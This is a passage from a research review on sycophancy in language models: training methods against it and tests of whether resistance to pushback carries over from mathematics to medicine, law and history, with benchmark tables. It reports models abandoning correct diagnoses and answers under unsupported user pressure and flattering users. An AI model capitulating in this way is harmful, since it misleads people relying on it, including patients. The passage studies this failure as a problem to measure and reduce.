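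step reward = *H*(answer before the step) − *H*(answer after the step)

Here *H* is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several answers and low when it puts most of it on one. If a step moves the model from an even split between two answers to a 90–10 split, entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the reward is about 0.53 before scaling. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring lines of reasoning more likely.

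By itself, this formula would also reward growing confidence in a wrong answer. SMART therefore adds a reward of 1 when the final answer is correct and 0 when it is not, so it still needs reference answers. Using only the uncertainty score on questions without reference answers would train the model to become more certain, whether or not it was right.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, on questions from many fields. During training, the user challenged the model's answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure". The model's accuracy under that challenge rose from 12.4 percent before training to 51.6 percent after training, close to the 55.6 percent it scored without a challenge. The researchers then changed the challenge to "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", which adds no argument or evidence.

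| Training | Accuracy under the usual challenge | Accuracy under the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Editing selected attention heads | 30.7% | 15.3% |
| RLVR with a reward for the final answer only | 36.6% | 16.7% |
| Imitating SMART's reasoning | 32.2% | 29.9% |
| SMART | 51.6% | 38.9% |

With ordinary RLVR, changing one sentence cut accuracy by more than half. The model seems to have learned much of its resistance as a response to one phrase. But there is no score for the untrained model under the new wording, so the new sentence may simply have been harder to resist. A model trained to imitate SMART's reasoning lost little accuracy, which suggests that training a model to work through the question carries over to new wordings better than rewarding only the final answer.

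Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the models would still concede when they were wrong. They took 1,000 wrong answers and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer to each question. Three small models accepted 64.8 to 79.6 percent of these corrections after training with SMART, and 35.9 to 50.2 percent after ordinary RLVR. Without a figure for the models before this training, it is unclear whether SMART preserved their willingness to concede or reduced it less than ordinary RLVR did.

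### Harder questions and new datasets

A larger step is to keep the same kind of dispute but test the model on questions from a different source. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) did this within science. Its method, Pressure-Tune, turned the school science questions in ARC-Challenge's training set into 11,190 short dialogues. In each, the model has given the right answer and the user insists on a wrong one. A stronger model with the answer key wrote a reply that explained the user's mistake and defended the original answer. Small open models then learned to imitate these replies.

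On new ARC-Challenge questions, the researchers had the user suggest a wrong option after every first answer, right or wrong. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

| Model | Right answers given up for the user's wrong one | Wrong answers exchanged for the user's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.1% → 12.5% | 80.5% → 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.3% → 41.7% | 100% → 77.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.1% → 31.8% | 100% → 72.4% |
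| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% → 12.0% | 99.6% → 34.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.2% → 62.0% | 97.5% → 79.6% |

The training dialogues contained only right first answers, yet the models also became less likely to abandon wrong ones. This did no harm in this test because the user's suggestion was also wrong, but it shows that firmness spread beyond the cases the models were trained on. Zhang and colleagues write that the method preserves responsiveness to valid feedback, but their dispute scores cover only wrong suggestions. A model could do perfectly in both the training and the test by never accepting pushback.

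They also report substantial improvements on GPQA-Diamond. This is transfer from school science to graduate-level science, but a gain on this test is hard to interpret. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B was right on only 51 of the 198 questions in the dispute test, about what guessing among four options would give. The main score counts every refusal of a wrong suggestion, so nearly three-quarters of it would concern answers that were already wrong. On any test of firmness in a subject it barely knows, a model could score well by defending guesses.

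Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) covered more subjects in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They trained five Google models on ARC, OpenBookQA (science questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of difficult tasks), and tested them on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Each training question came in two versions, one plain and one in which a user stated a preference for a wrong answer. The researchers trained the model to answer both versions as it had answered the plain one. A variant instead trained the model's internal activity on the question to be the same in both versions. Another used DPO to train the model to prefer its answer to the plain version over the one it gave after reading the user's opinion.

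| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer, before | After training on words | After training on internal activity | After DPO | MMLU accuracy before and after training on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
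| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

This experiment has the clearest figures of the group for a change of dataset and a wider range of subjects. Four of the five models improved by 10 to 13 points after training on words, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash started higher and gained only 3 points. But the user's opinion came with the question, so the models never had to defend an answer they had already given. MMLU also includes a lot of science, and the scores are pooled, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from law, medicine or history.

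The method trains the model to match its own answer to the plain question. The researchers used the answer key to choose a wrong option for the user to favor, but not to decide what the model should reply. A developer could therefore apply something similar to a diagnosis that no program can check, by training the model to give the same diagnosis with and without the doctor's opinion. But if the model's diagnosis without that opinion is wrong, this training makes it stick to the error. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency methods assume good behavior on the plain question, and that the models may learn to ignore too much. A doctor's opinion is often evidence about the patient, so a model that treats it as irrelevant loses information.

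The quality of the target answers also mattered. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on old replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent, and it followed users' wrong suggestions more often.

SMART lost more of its gain when the dataset changed. Beigi and colleagues used it to train Llama 2 on synthetic questions that included a user's false claim, then tested the model on false claims from their usual benchmark. The model scored 24.5 percent, compared with 6.8 percent without training and 48.4 percent after training on the benchmark's own kind of question. With ordinary RLVR, it scored 17.3 percent after training on the synthetic questions and 28.0 percent after training on the benchmark's kind. About 43 percent of the gain from SMART and half of the gain from RLVR carried over, even though the kind of sycophancy was the same.

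### A new kind of sycophancy

Beigi and colleagues also used one kind of sycophancy question to train Llama 2 and another to test it. One kind already contains the user's false claim, while in the other the user challenges the model only after it has answered correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | No training | SMART | RLVR | SMART, if trained on the tested kind | RLVR, if trained on the tested kind |
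|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges after an answer | False claims in the question | 6.8% | 35.2% | 14.2% | 48.4% | 28.0% |
| False claims in the question | Challenges after an answer | 12.4% | 31.6% | 18.9% | 51.6% | 36.6% |

SMART kept 68 percent of its possible gain when the model was trained on challenges and tested on false claims, and 49 percent in the other direction. Ordinary RLVR, which rewards only the final answer, kept 35 and 27 percent. It is the closest of these methods to what developers use for math and code, and most of the resistance it taught did not carry over even to a closely related behavior. These figures come from one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, so a current model might generalize better.

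SMART's performance dropped more when the dataset changed than when the kind of sycophancy changed, while the opposite was true for ordinary RLVR. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that a test in law is "farther" from math than a new phrasing is, and would need to measure the effect of each change separately.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for the boundary inside the model. They did not retrain it. They removed a few of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and observed which behaviors changed. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the chance of a sycophantic reply:

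score(*w*) = average of −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

The loss ℓ is higher when the reply is less likely, so a high score means that a weight helps to produce the reply. The researchers calculated the scores from 512 cases in which the model had abandoned a correct answer to a commonsense or school science question. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary replies, then set 1,000 others, about one weight in ten million, to zero in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

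Both models then gave in to users less often, including on OpenBookQA, a dataset not used to choose the weights. The effect held with new phrasings and new kinds of pressure, such as a user who gives a reason for the wrong answer or says they hope it is right. Scores on reading, factual and coding tests changed little. Giving in on factual questions therefore seems to depend partly on the same small set of weights across datasets and wordings, which is some reason to expect resistance to carry over from one factual subject to another.

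Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same weights support other forms of sycophancy, namely excessive praise for a user's work or excessive approval of their judgments and moral views. A model that learns to defend a correct answer about a date or a drug interaction might therefore still praise a weak legal argument or accept a patient's one-sided account of a quarrel.

The change also made the models less willing to accept corrections from experts, textbooks and lookup tools, even when these sources pointed to the right answer. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights again using only claims from such sources, about a third matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 percent, so giving in to pushback and learning from these sources depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

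Large models show a similar link in their behavior. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a trustworthy source's suggestion 27 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. In half of these cases, the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong, so Opus 5 also missed many corrections by rarely switching. However, the models could reply only with an option letter, and Lee found that a shared tendency to switch mattered less when models were allowed to reason.

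### From number puzzles to mathematics

The experiment furthest from pushback replaces the dispute with a different task. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted a 1960 psychology experiment in which people had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers. The participants knew that 2-4-6 followed the rule and could ask whether other triples did. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested only triples that fit, such as 8-10-12. Each "yes" seemed to support their guess, although the real rule was any three increasing numbers. Testing 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake.

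Language models often behave in the same way. Jhaveri and colleagues gave 11 of them up to 45 turns to find a rule, and recorded how often they proposed a triple that contradicted their current guess. Models that tested more such triples tended to succeed more often. Instructions that psychologists had developed to encourage people to look for counterexamples raised the models' average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 21 to 40 percent when it had to track both the rule and its opposite.

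The researchers then fine-tuned models on behavior produced with these instructions, to make the models look for counterexamples without being told to. In the training puzzles, a program can check any triple against the hidden rule. The fine-tuned models also did better on another discovery task, the Blicket test, and on mathematics problems, where they became better at correcting their own wrong solutions.

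This is transfer across tasks, but from puzzles to math, which is also checkable. Nobody disputed the models' answers either, and the results for SCoRe showed that good self-correction does not guarantee good judgment in a dispute. The habit of looking for counterexamples could still help with a diagnosis, since a model might ask which test result would rule it out. But each question in the puzzle gets an immediate and reliable "yes" or "no", while a test result on a hospital ward may be delayed or ambiguous.

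A habit of agreeing could carry over to other subjects just as resistance does. If a developer trains a model on arithmetic conversations in which the user always supplies the correct answer, the model earns the same reward for accepting the user's number as for recalculating the sum. If it learns to accept, it may do the same when a user proposes the wrong drug dose. Ma and colleagues found that a model trained on word problems only to accept good evidence also gave in more often to unsupported pressure. They trained and tested on the same kind of question, so their result does not show whether the habit would reach medicine. It does show why arithmetic disputes need users who are sometimes wrong, just as Pressure-Tune's dialogues would need users who are sometimes right.

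### Evidence about uncheckable questions

Every experiment here measured results on questions with stored answers or known rules. The table shows what evidence each one gives for transfer to questions without an automatic check, and what it leaves open.

| Experiment | Source of the right answers | Evidence about uncheckable questions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math fine-tuning (Petrov and colleagues) | Competition solutions, with a model judging the replies | Imitating good replies may add little even within math, so broad transfer is not automatic | Any effect outside math, or on pushback after an answer |
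| Balanced persuasion training (Tan and colleagues) | Exam keys and labeled safe answers | Judgment improves more where the right answers seem to share a pattern | Transfer to a subject left out of training |
| SMART (Beigi and colleagues) | Benchmark answers | Firmness learned from a final-answer reward can depend heavily on wording and dataset | Results by subject, and results for current models |
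| Pressure-Tune (Zhang and colleagues) | School and graduate science keys | Firmness can spread to answers that are wrong | Whether the models would accept a right correction |
| Consistency training (Irpan and colleagues) | MMLU's key for the test, the model's own answers as training targets | Training targets do not have to come from an answer key | Whether the models would ignore a user who is right |
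| Weight removal (Shapira and colleagues) | Keys to commonsense and science questions | Yielding on different factual datasets has a partly shared basis, which also supports useful corrections | Whether training could separate the two, and whether law or medicine relies on the same weights |
| Rule discovery (Jhaveri and colleagues) | Hidden rules that a program can test | A habit of seeking counterexamples can carry over to another task | Whether it helps when a user disputes an answer and no reliable feedback follows |

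## Giving way in medicine, law, history and science

In several recent tests, language models gave up correct diagnoses more easily than correct answers to sums. This behavior looks like a relapse, but it could arise in three ways. The first is failed transfer, where training made the model firmer in mathematics but not in medicine. The second is wear-down, where the model defends its diagnosis at first but drops it after several challenges. The third is later loss, where the model used to hold its diagnoses until a further round of training undid this. Each takes different evidence to establish and would need a different fix.

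| Kind of relapse | What an experimenter has to measure | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Failed transfer | Both subjects, before and after the training | A finished model that is firmer in one subject |
| Wear-down | The same dispute, turn by turn | A single challenge |
| Later loss | Copies of one model from successive stages of training | Two different models |

A gap between subjects doesn't by itself prove failed transfer. Suppose training cuts capitulation from 60 to 30 percent in mathematics and from 90 to 60 percent in medicine. The finished model gives way twice as often in medicine, even though capitulation fell by 30 points in both subjects. The closest thing to a demonstration of failed transfer is Yang and colleagues' finding that training SmolLM3, a small model, on reasoning material nearly eliminated capitulation in mathematics but did not reduce it in medicine. Most of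 the studies below tested finished models, so they can't show whether resistance learned in training carried over.

### Eight hundred medical questions under pressure

The most detailed medical test is MED-STRESS, from *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026). It contains 800 exam and research questions, 200 from each of four medical benchmarks. The researchers used only questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered correctly and for similar reasons, which should have removed most borderline cases.

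After a model gave the right answer, a simulated user challenged it for three turns in one of four ways. The user asked it to check its answer, disagreed as a chief of medicine, offered a plausible but false physiological argument, or warned that a wrong alternative was safer. None of these challenges added evidence about the patient. By the third turn, GPT-4o had given up 16.2 percent of its right answers when asked to check them, 58.1 percent under the safety warning, 63.1 percent under the false argument and 96.2 percent when the chief of medicine disagreed.

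The next table averages results across the four kinds of pressure. In the last column, the models' instructions gave them a professional role and told them to put evidence above deference.

| Model | Released | Right before pressure | Right answers kept after three turns | Kept with the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 97.9% | 41.5% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 96.6% | 62.7% | 96.6% |
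| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 96.0% | 86.2% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 93.8% | 92.2% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 93.4% | 65.1% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2025 | 93.0% | 58.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 82.0% | 80.4% | 94.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 2024 | 78.8% | 7.2% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 68.3% | 1.6% | 8.0% |

High accuracy clearly didn't ensure firmness here, although the accuracy scores are inflated for the three models that helped to select the questions. GPT-4o was the most accurate but kept fewer than half of its right answers when challenged. Adding a few paragraphs of instructions raised that share to 92.8 percent, so missing medical knowledge can't explain most of the answers it gave up. The instructions may simply have made it reject any challenge, though. The test can't rule this out, because it challenged only right answers, and a model that rejected every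 challenge would have scored 100 percent.

DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it heavily with verifiable rewards. Under pushback, it kept 86.2 percent of its right answers, compared with 65.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, and Xiao and colleagues credit its habit of reasoning at length. The difference is only weak evidence of transfer from mathematics to medicine, because the two models came out 11 months apart and differed in other parts of their training. Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers did not include for its reasoning, also came within six points of R1. And R1 was among the least steady of the reasoning models that Li and colleagues challenged repeatedly.

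Medical tuning did little to help models resist pushback. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model specialized in medical reasoning, answered about ten percentage points more of the questions correctly than Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of the same size. Under pushback, it kept 7.2 percent of its correct answers, compared with 1.6 percent for Llama.

### Training on medical disputes

Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the small models on DeepSeek-R1's replies to the same kinds of pressure, using medical questions left out of the test. Before training, GPT-4o filtered the replies, and experts reviewed a fifth of them for sound reasoning. After training, Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.8 percent of its right answers through all three turns. Its accuracy before any pressure also rose, from 68.3 to 76.9 percent.

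The model's firmness came from practice in disputes. When the researchers trained the same model only on R1's reasoning about the original questions, with no challenges, it kept 6.4 percent of its right answers. The model trained on disputes kept 99.75 percent, even on 200 cases in which GPT-4o had rephrased the challenges or switched their language.

The most useful result on transfer comes from testing a medically trained model on FARM, a collection of general factual questions where a persuader argues for misinformation. Across FARM's four question sets, the model kept between 25 and 50 percent of its right answers before the medical training and between 63 and 86 percent after it. Firmness can therefore carry over from one subject to another, although this transfer, from medicine to general facts, is in the opposite direction from the one developers usually hope for. Because FARM's persuader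 is always wrong, the test can't show whether good judgment carried over too.

There is reason to doubt that it did. Xiao and colleagues also gave models valid clinical evidence after the models had answered wrongly. They compared their method with Tan and colleagues' balanced training and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' persuasion-balanced training.

| Training | Right answers kept under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after valid evidence | Correct behavior overall |
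|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' balanced training | 11.2% | 98.0% | 35.7% |
| Persuasion-balanced training | 61.4% | 78.4% | 68.4% |
| Medical disputes | 99.8% | 59.7% | 90.0% |

The model trained on medical disputes kept about 40 of every 100 wrong diagnoses when shown evidence that should have changed them. The comparison doesn't give this rate for the untrained model, so the training's exact effect on it is unknown. The trained model still has the highest overall score because most first answers were right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, it would lose that lead once fewer than about a third of first answers were right, as might happen with rare diseases.

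The model's internal activity also suggests that part of what it learned is a general reluctance to change its answers. The researchers averaged the difference in activity between the trained and untrained Llama on ten cases, then added that average to the untrained model's activity as it ran. On licensing-exam questions, the share of right answers it kept under pushback rose from zero to 24.6 percent. The addition was the same for every question, so it carried no information about a particular patient. The full training still did far better than this addition alone.

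### Wearing down over several turns

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, challenged ten models' medical answers four times in a fixed order. The user first sounded confused, then restated the objection or a related misconception, then offered a personal anecdote, and finally questioned whether an AI could be trusted. One set of questions used 897 case reports that called for an open-ended diagnosis, and the other had 1,000 yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. The table gives the share of first answers, right or wrong, that a model never changed.

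| Model | Released | Diagnoses, after one challenge | Diagnoses, after four | Yes/no/maybe, after one | Yes/no/maybe, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 97.2% | 81.3% | 89.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 62.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 73.6% | 38.6% | 44.8% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 53.4% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 41.2% | 4.7% | 53.9% | 14.3% |

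These shares can only fall, because a case counts as lost from the first change onward even if the model later returns to its answer. The losses are uneven. On the yes/no/maybe questions, GPT-5 changed 38 percent of its answers at the first challenge and 56 percent of the remaining ones at the second, but only 26 and 13 percent of those remaining at the third and fourth. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 3 percent of its remaining diagnoses at each challenge except the anecdote, where it lost 11 percent. That looks more like weakness to a particular kind of challenge than the effect of repeated challenges, but the study can't separate the two because every conversation used the same order.

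MED-STRESS has a similar problem, because its challenges grow stronger from turn to turn. Its figures imply that GPT-4o had dropped an average of 45 percent of its right answers over the first two turns with the chief of medicine, and 96 percent by the third. Requests to check the answer changed less between turns, and with those GPT-4o had dropped an average of 7 percent over the first two turns and 16 percent by the third. The results for these requests are better evidence that repetition wears the model down, but the effect is much smaller.

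Newer models still give way under sustained pressure. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user react to a model's replies over five messages, in 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. The eight models included GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, all released in September 2026. With ordinary instructions, failure rates ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 percent. Of the failures the judge cited, 94 percent came after the model's first reply. These rates include flattery and one-sided advice as well as capitulation. Yielding to pressure without new evidence was the most common failure, occurring in an average of 33 percent of scenarios.

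Telling the models to prioritize accuracy lowered GPT-6 Astra's failure rate to 3.1 percent and Gemini's to 7.4 percent. The judge also checked whether the models refused to update when the user supplied good evidence, and found no such refusals in any of the 16 runs. However, the models became colder and more often ignored distress the user had mentioned.

### Firmness lost in later training

Testing whether a model loses resistance to pushback later in training requires copies of it from different stages. Yang and colleagues had such copies and ran each one on SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that challenges a model's answers to math and medical questions. The table shows the share of correct answers each copy abandoned, with math and medicine combined.

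| Model | After imitating example replies | After preference training | Final copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |

OLMo 3 lost firmness at both later stages, while the other two models gained some, so further training doesn't generally reduce firmness. But the pooled results hide a clearer loss in SmolLM3. After training on the reasoning material, it had nearly stopped giving way in mathematics, but the finished model again gave up a quarter of its right answers there. In medicine, SmolLM3 had shown little firmness even before the later training.

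### Medicine compared with mathematics

SycEval's headline sycophancy rates are a poor guide to differences between subjects, because a model that corrects a mistake raises them as much as one that abandons a right answer. According to Gupta and colleagues, SycEval reports sycophancy in 56.5 percent of math disputes when the objection follows the model's answer and 61.8 percent when it comes first, but no significant difference between the two orders in medicine.

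Pulipaka and colleagues found that the number of changed answers depends heavily on the grader. They put 400 of the benchmark's math and medical questions to GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, and used the strongest rebuttal, which combines a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. With GPT-4o as the grader, 93 answers changed in correctness, 47 from right to wrong and 46 from wrong to right. With Gemini 3.8 Flash grading the same replies, only 40 changed, 19 from right to wrong and 21 from wrong to right. The researchers read the 20 of those 40 exchanges in which their own judge found no sycophancy. Nine were valid corrections, and in the other 11 the model had kept a right answer that the grader misread. By either grader's count, harmful changes affected at most about 12 percent of the questions. The paper doesn't divide the results by subject, so they don't show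 whether Luna is firmer in mathematics than in medicine.

When Yang and colleagues counted only harmful changes, finished small models such as Tülu 3 gave way far more often in medicine than in mathematics, though the grading problems described earlier may affect this result.

Images give a similar result in larger models. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on pathology slides and mathematical figures. When the user's wrong answer came with the question, the models' reasoning gave way in 63.6 percent of pathology cases and 41.6 percent of math cases. When it came as a challenge to an answer already given, the pathology rate rose to 71.1 percent, while the math rate fell. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the pathology rate reached 95.7 percent. (The final answers nearly always went the same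 way as the reasoning.)

Much of this gap may come from lucky guesses. The pathology questions all had yes or no answers, so guessing would get about 75 of the 150 right. The five models got between 79 and 99. If Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest, could answer some questions and guessed the rest, about 51 of its 99 right answers were guesses, which it would have little reason to defend. The math problems had more options, so guesses were less likely to be right. With a yes-or-no question, any objection also implies the other answer, since rejecting "yes" leaves only "no".

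A second experiment suggests that a model's reasoning does affect whether it gives way. Islam and colleagues took cases in which models had given way under every kind of pressure and replaced the faulty reasoning with the model's own earlier, correct reasoning, leaving the user's claim in place. This restored 79.2 percent of the math answers but only 31.4 percent of the pathology answers. The difference is what one would expect if models hold firm in math by working the problem out again, because a written derivation can support an answer in a way that a sentence about the color of a cell can't.

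Mathematics had no such advantage in a tutoring test. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a simulated student stated a textbook misconception and then pressed the tutor to agree. The student cited class notes, asked not to be told they were wrong, or defended the mistake with advanced jargon from another context. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, each gave in about 14 percent of the time.

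| Subject | Replies that gave in, both models |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | 17.5% |
| Economics | 16.9% |
| Mathematics | 13.6% |
| Physics | 13.2% |
| Computer science | 12.8% |
| Biology | 10.4% |

The kind of pressure mattered more than the subject. Claude gave in to misplaced jargon 26.2 percent of the time in mathematics and 30.2 percent in chemistry. GPT-5.2 gave in to requests for reassurance 28.6 percent of the time in economics. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain, because the same two models judged the replies and disagreed on 11.7 percent of them, and the researchers decided those cases themselves. As a judge, GPT-5.2 found no fault with any of its own replies. Even so, a model that could check a student's algebra did not reliably do so under pressure from the student.

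### Knowledge, plausible challenges and the choice of questions

A model may also yield more in medicine because its medical knowledge is weaker, false medical claims are more convincing, or a test happens to use certain questions. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, separated some of these explanations in 1.2 million trials. They challenged five open models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 consumer-health questions, each paired with a false claim that a physician had checked. GPT-OSS-120B gave up 0.4 percent of its right answers. Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not protect a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which gave up 14.1 percent, the most of the five.

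**Weaker knowledge** explains only part of the capitulation. In half of the trials, the instructions contained the verified answer, and the models still gave up 6.3 percent of their right answers, compared with 7.8 percent in the other half. This raw difference probably understates the effect of knowledge, because the extra help also let models answer harder questions correctly, which added those questions to the count. After adjustment for the question and the model, the odds of capitulation were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer. Mathematics shows a similar pattern. Among the ten models that Petrov and colleagues tested on false theorems in 2025, better problem solvers tended to accept fewer of them (a correlation of −0.62), but DeepSeek-V3.1, the third-best solver, accepted very many.

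Ping and colleagues found that models gave way less often when a user challenged their answer with invented evidence, giving up 8.7 percent of right answers when the user offered no evidence, 6.6 percent when the user cited an invented article, and 5.7 percent when the user cited invented guidelines. A false claim about a drug may sound more plausible than a false sum, but these results suggest that plausibility is not the main reason models give way. Invented evidence did increase errors when it came with the original question.

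The challenger's claimed status had a more consistent effect. The odds of capitulation were 2.6 times as high when the challenger claimed to be a physician rather than a layperson, and GPT-4o's collapse when challenged by the chief of medicine fits this pattern. Deferring to a doctor is often sensible in practice, because the doctor has seen the patient. But the doctor in these tests was always wrong, so a model that treated the title as weak evidence that the challenger was right would lose points, even though the same habit might help it in a hospital.

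Ping and colleagues also examined the reasoning of two of the models in the trials that supplied the verified answer. The models gave way about 77 percent of the time when more than 40 percent of the sentences in their reasoning after a challenge were about their own earlier answer, rather than the medical facts or the user's claim. When less of the reasoning was about that answer, they gave way less than 2 percent of the time. The cause could run either way, since a model that is already about to concede may write more about its mistake.

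Capitulation varied more between questions than between models. A question one standard deviation more prone to capitulation than average multiplied the odds of it by about 16, while a model one standard deviation more prone multiplied them by 5.6. Models gave way most often on questions about epidemiology and risk factors, such as how many people have a disease. They did so on 16.6 percent of these questions, counting false claims put to them before and after they answered, but on only 1.8 percent of questions about the general nature and outlook of a disease. There were only 45 epidemiology questions, but the result fits Hussain and Nielbo's finding that models abandon numbers more readily than names. Comparing mathematics with only one of these groups could make resistance in medicine look very weak or quite strong, depending on the group.

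Question format also matters. After four challenges, nine of the ten models Kim and colleagues tested had kept fewer answers on yes/no/maybe questions than on open diagnoses, which seems odd if answers to open questions are harder to defend. But their judge counted any move among yes, no and maybe as a change, while it counted a new diagnosis as a change only if it contradicted the old one. Softening "yes" to "maybe" would therefore count as a change, but softening "pneumonia" to "probably pneumonia" would not.

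The question format may also explain another strange result from Kim and colleagues. By the fourth challenge on the yes/no/maybe questions, GPT-5 had abandoned 88.4 percent of its right answers but only 68.4 percent of its wrong ones. The OpenAI models tended to choose "maybe" and stick with it. If many of those "maybe" answers were wrong, GPT-5 would have abandoned fewer wrong answers simply because "maybe" is hard to argue against.

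The timing of a challenge, like other features of format, can look like an effect of subject. SycEval found that models gave way more often in mathematics when an objection came before their answer than after it. Ping and colleagues found the opposite in medicine, where the rate was 7.0 percent for objections after the answer and 2.5 percent for those before it. Gupta and colleagues traced much of SycEval's result to wording, because its two mildest objections named a rival answer only when they came before the model's answer. When the objections named a rival answer in both positions, models gave way more often after answering in three of five tests, as in the medical study.

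### Law, history and contested science

These medical rates are not a good guide to law or history. The challengers in MED-STRESS added no evidence, so a model was always right to keep its answer. A lawyer who disputes a model's reading of a precedent will usually cite something in support, and a historian may point to a source that makes the first answer less certain without making it wrong.

Li and colleagues compared reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with stored answers and found that accuracy under challenge fell further in law and the social sciences than in medicine and the humanities. FIGS, which tested models from late 2026, groups law with health and finance, so it doesn't give a separate failure rate for law. Across its six categories, failures were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in science and technology. Neither study measured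 the models before and after training on mathematics, so neither can show that firmness learned from that training failed to carry over to law.

The closest result for history comes from Hussain and Nielbo, who found that models give up correct dates more readily than correct names. This finding concerns isolated facts, not disputes over what caused events.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, tested Qwen-Plus, Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) on 12,165 yes-or-no questions taken from real searches and covering ten topics. Some topics made models more likely to abandon a right answer, but the topics differed from model to model. This is evidence against some subjects being inherently harder to defend, because those subjects should have caused trouble for all three models. However, the user's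 opinion came with the question, so the study did not test pushback on an answer already given.

The study also allowed the answer "uncertain", which matters for history and contested science. When the user stated a false belief, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning changed 12.1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and 18.4 percent to "uncertain". A test that counted only wrong answers would have missed most of the lost right answers. Telling Doubao, also without reasoning, to judge independently reduced its wrong answers from 21.6 to 12.3 percent of the total, but it also reduced right answers from 42.1 to 37.8 percent and raised "uncertain" from 36.3 to 50.0 percent.

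On these questions, answering "uncertain" meant retreating from a known fact. But "uncertain" might be the best answer to a question that divides specialists, and a scorer would need to know how much they disagree before calling it capitulation. The chemistry and biology items in the tutoring test avoid this difficulty because they concern settled textbook points. They show whether a tutor will correct a student who is plainly wrong, which is a different task from defending one side of a live scientific dispute against an informed critic.

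## Expert grades, consensus and rubrics as substitutes for a check

A developer who wants a model to handle medical or legal disputes well could train it on those disputes directly, instead of hoping that training on math carries over. The training would still need a reward, and without an automatic check, the developer has to use a substitute label to score both the model's first answer and its answer after a challenge.

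| Substitute label | What it measures | Main cost | Scoring the answer after a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's grade | One person's opinion of a reply | Expert time for every reply | The expert reads the challenge and grades again |
| Panel majority | The commonest expert view | Several experts per question | Needs a new vote if the challenge adds a fact |
| Comparison with an expert's reference | Agreement with a stored answer, as a model judges it | One expert answer per question | Needs a new reference if the challenge adds a fact |
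| Rubric scored by a model | How many listed features a reply has | Writing and checking the list | Needs items about the challenge |
| Agreement among models | The answer that models give most often | Computing time only | Needs no experts, but a new vote rewards whatever models tend to do under pressure |

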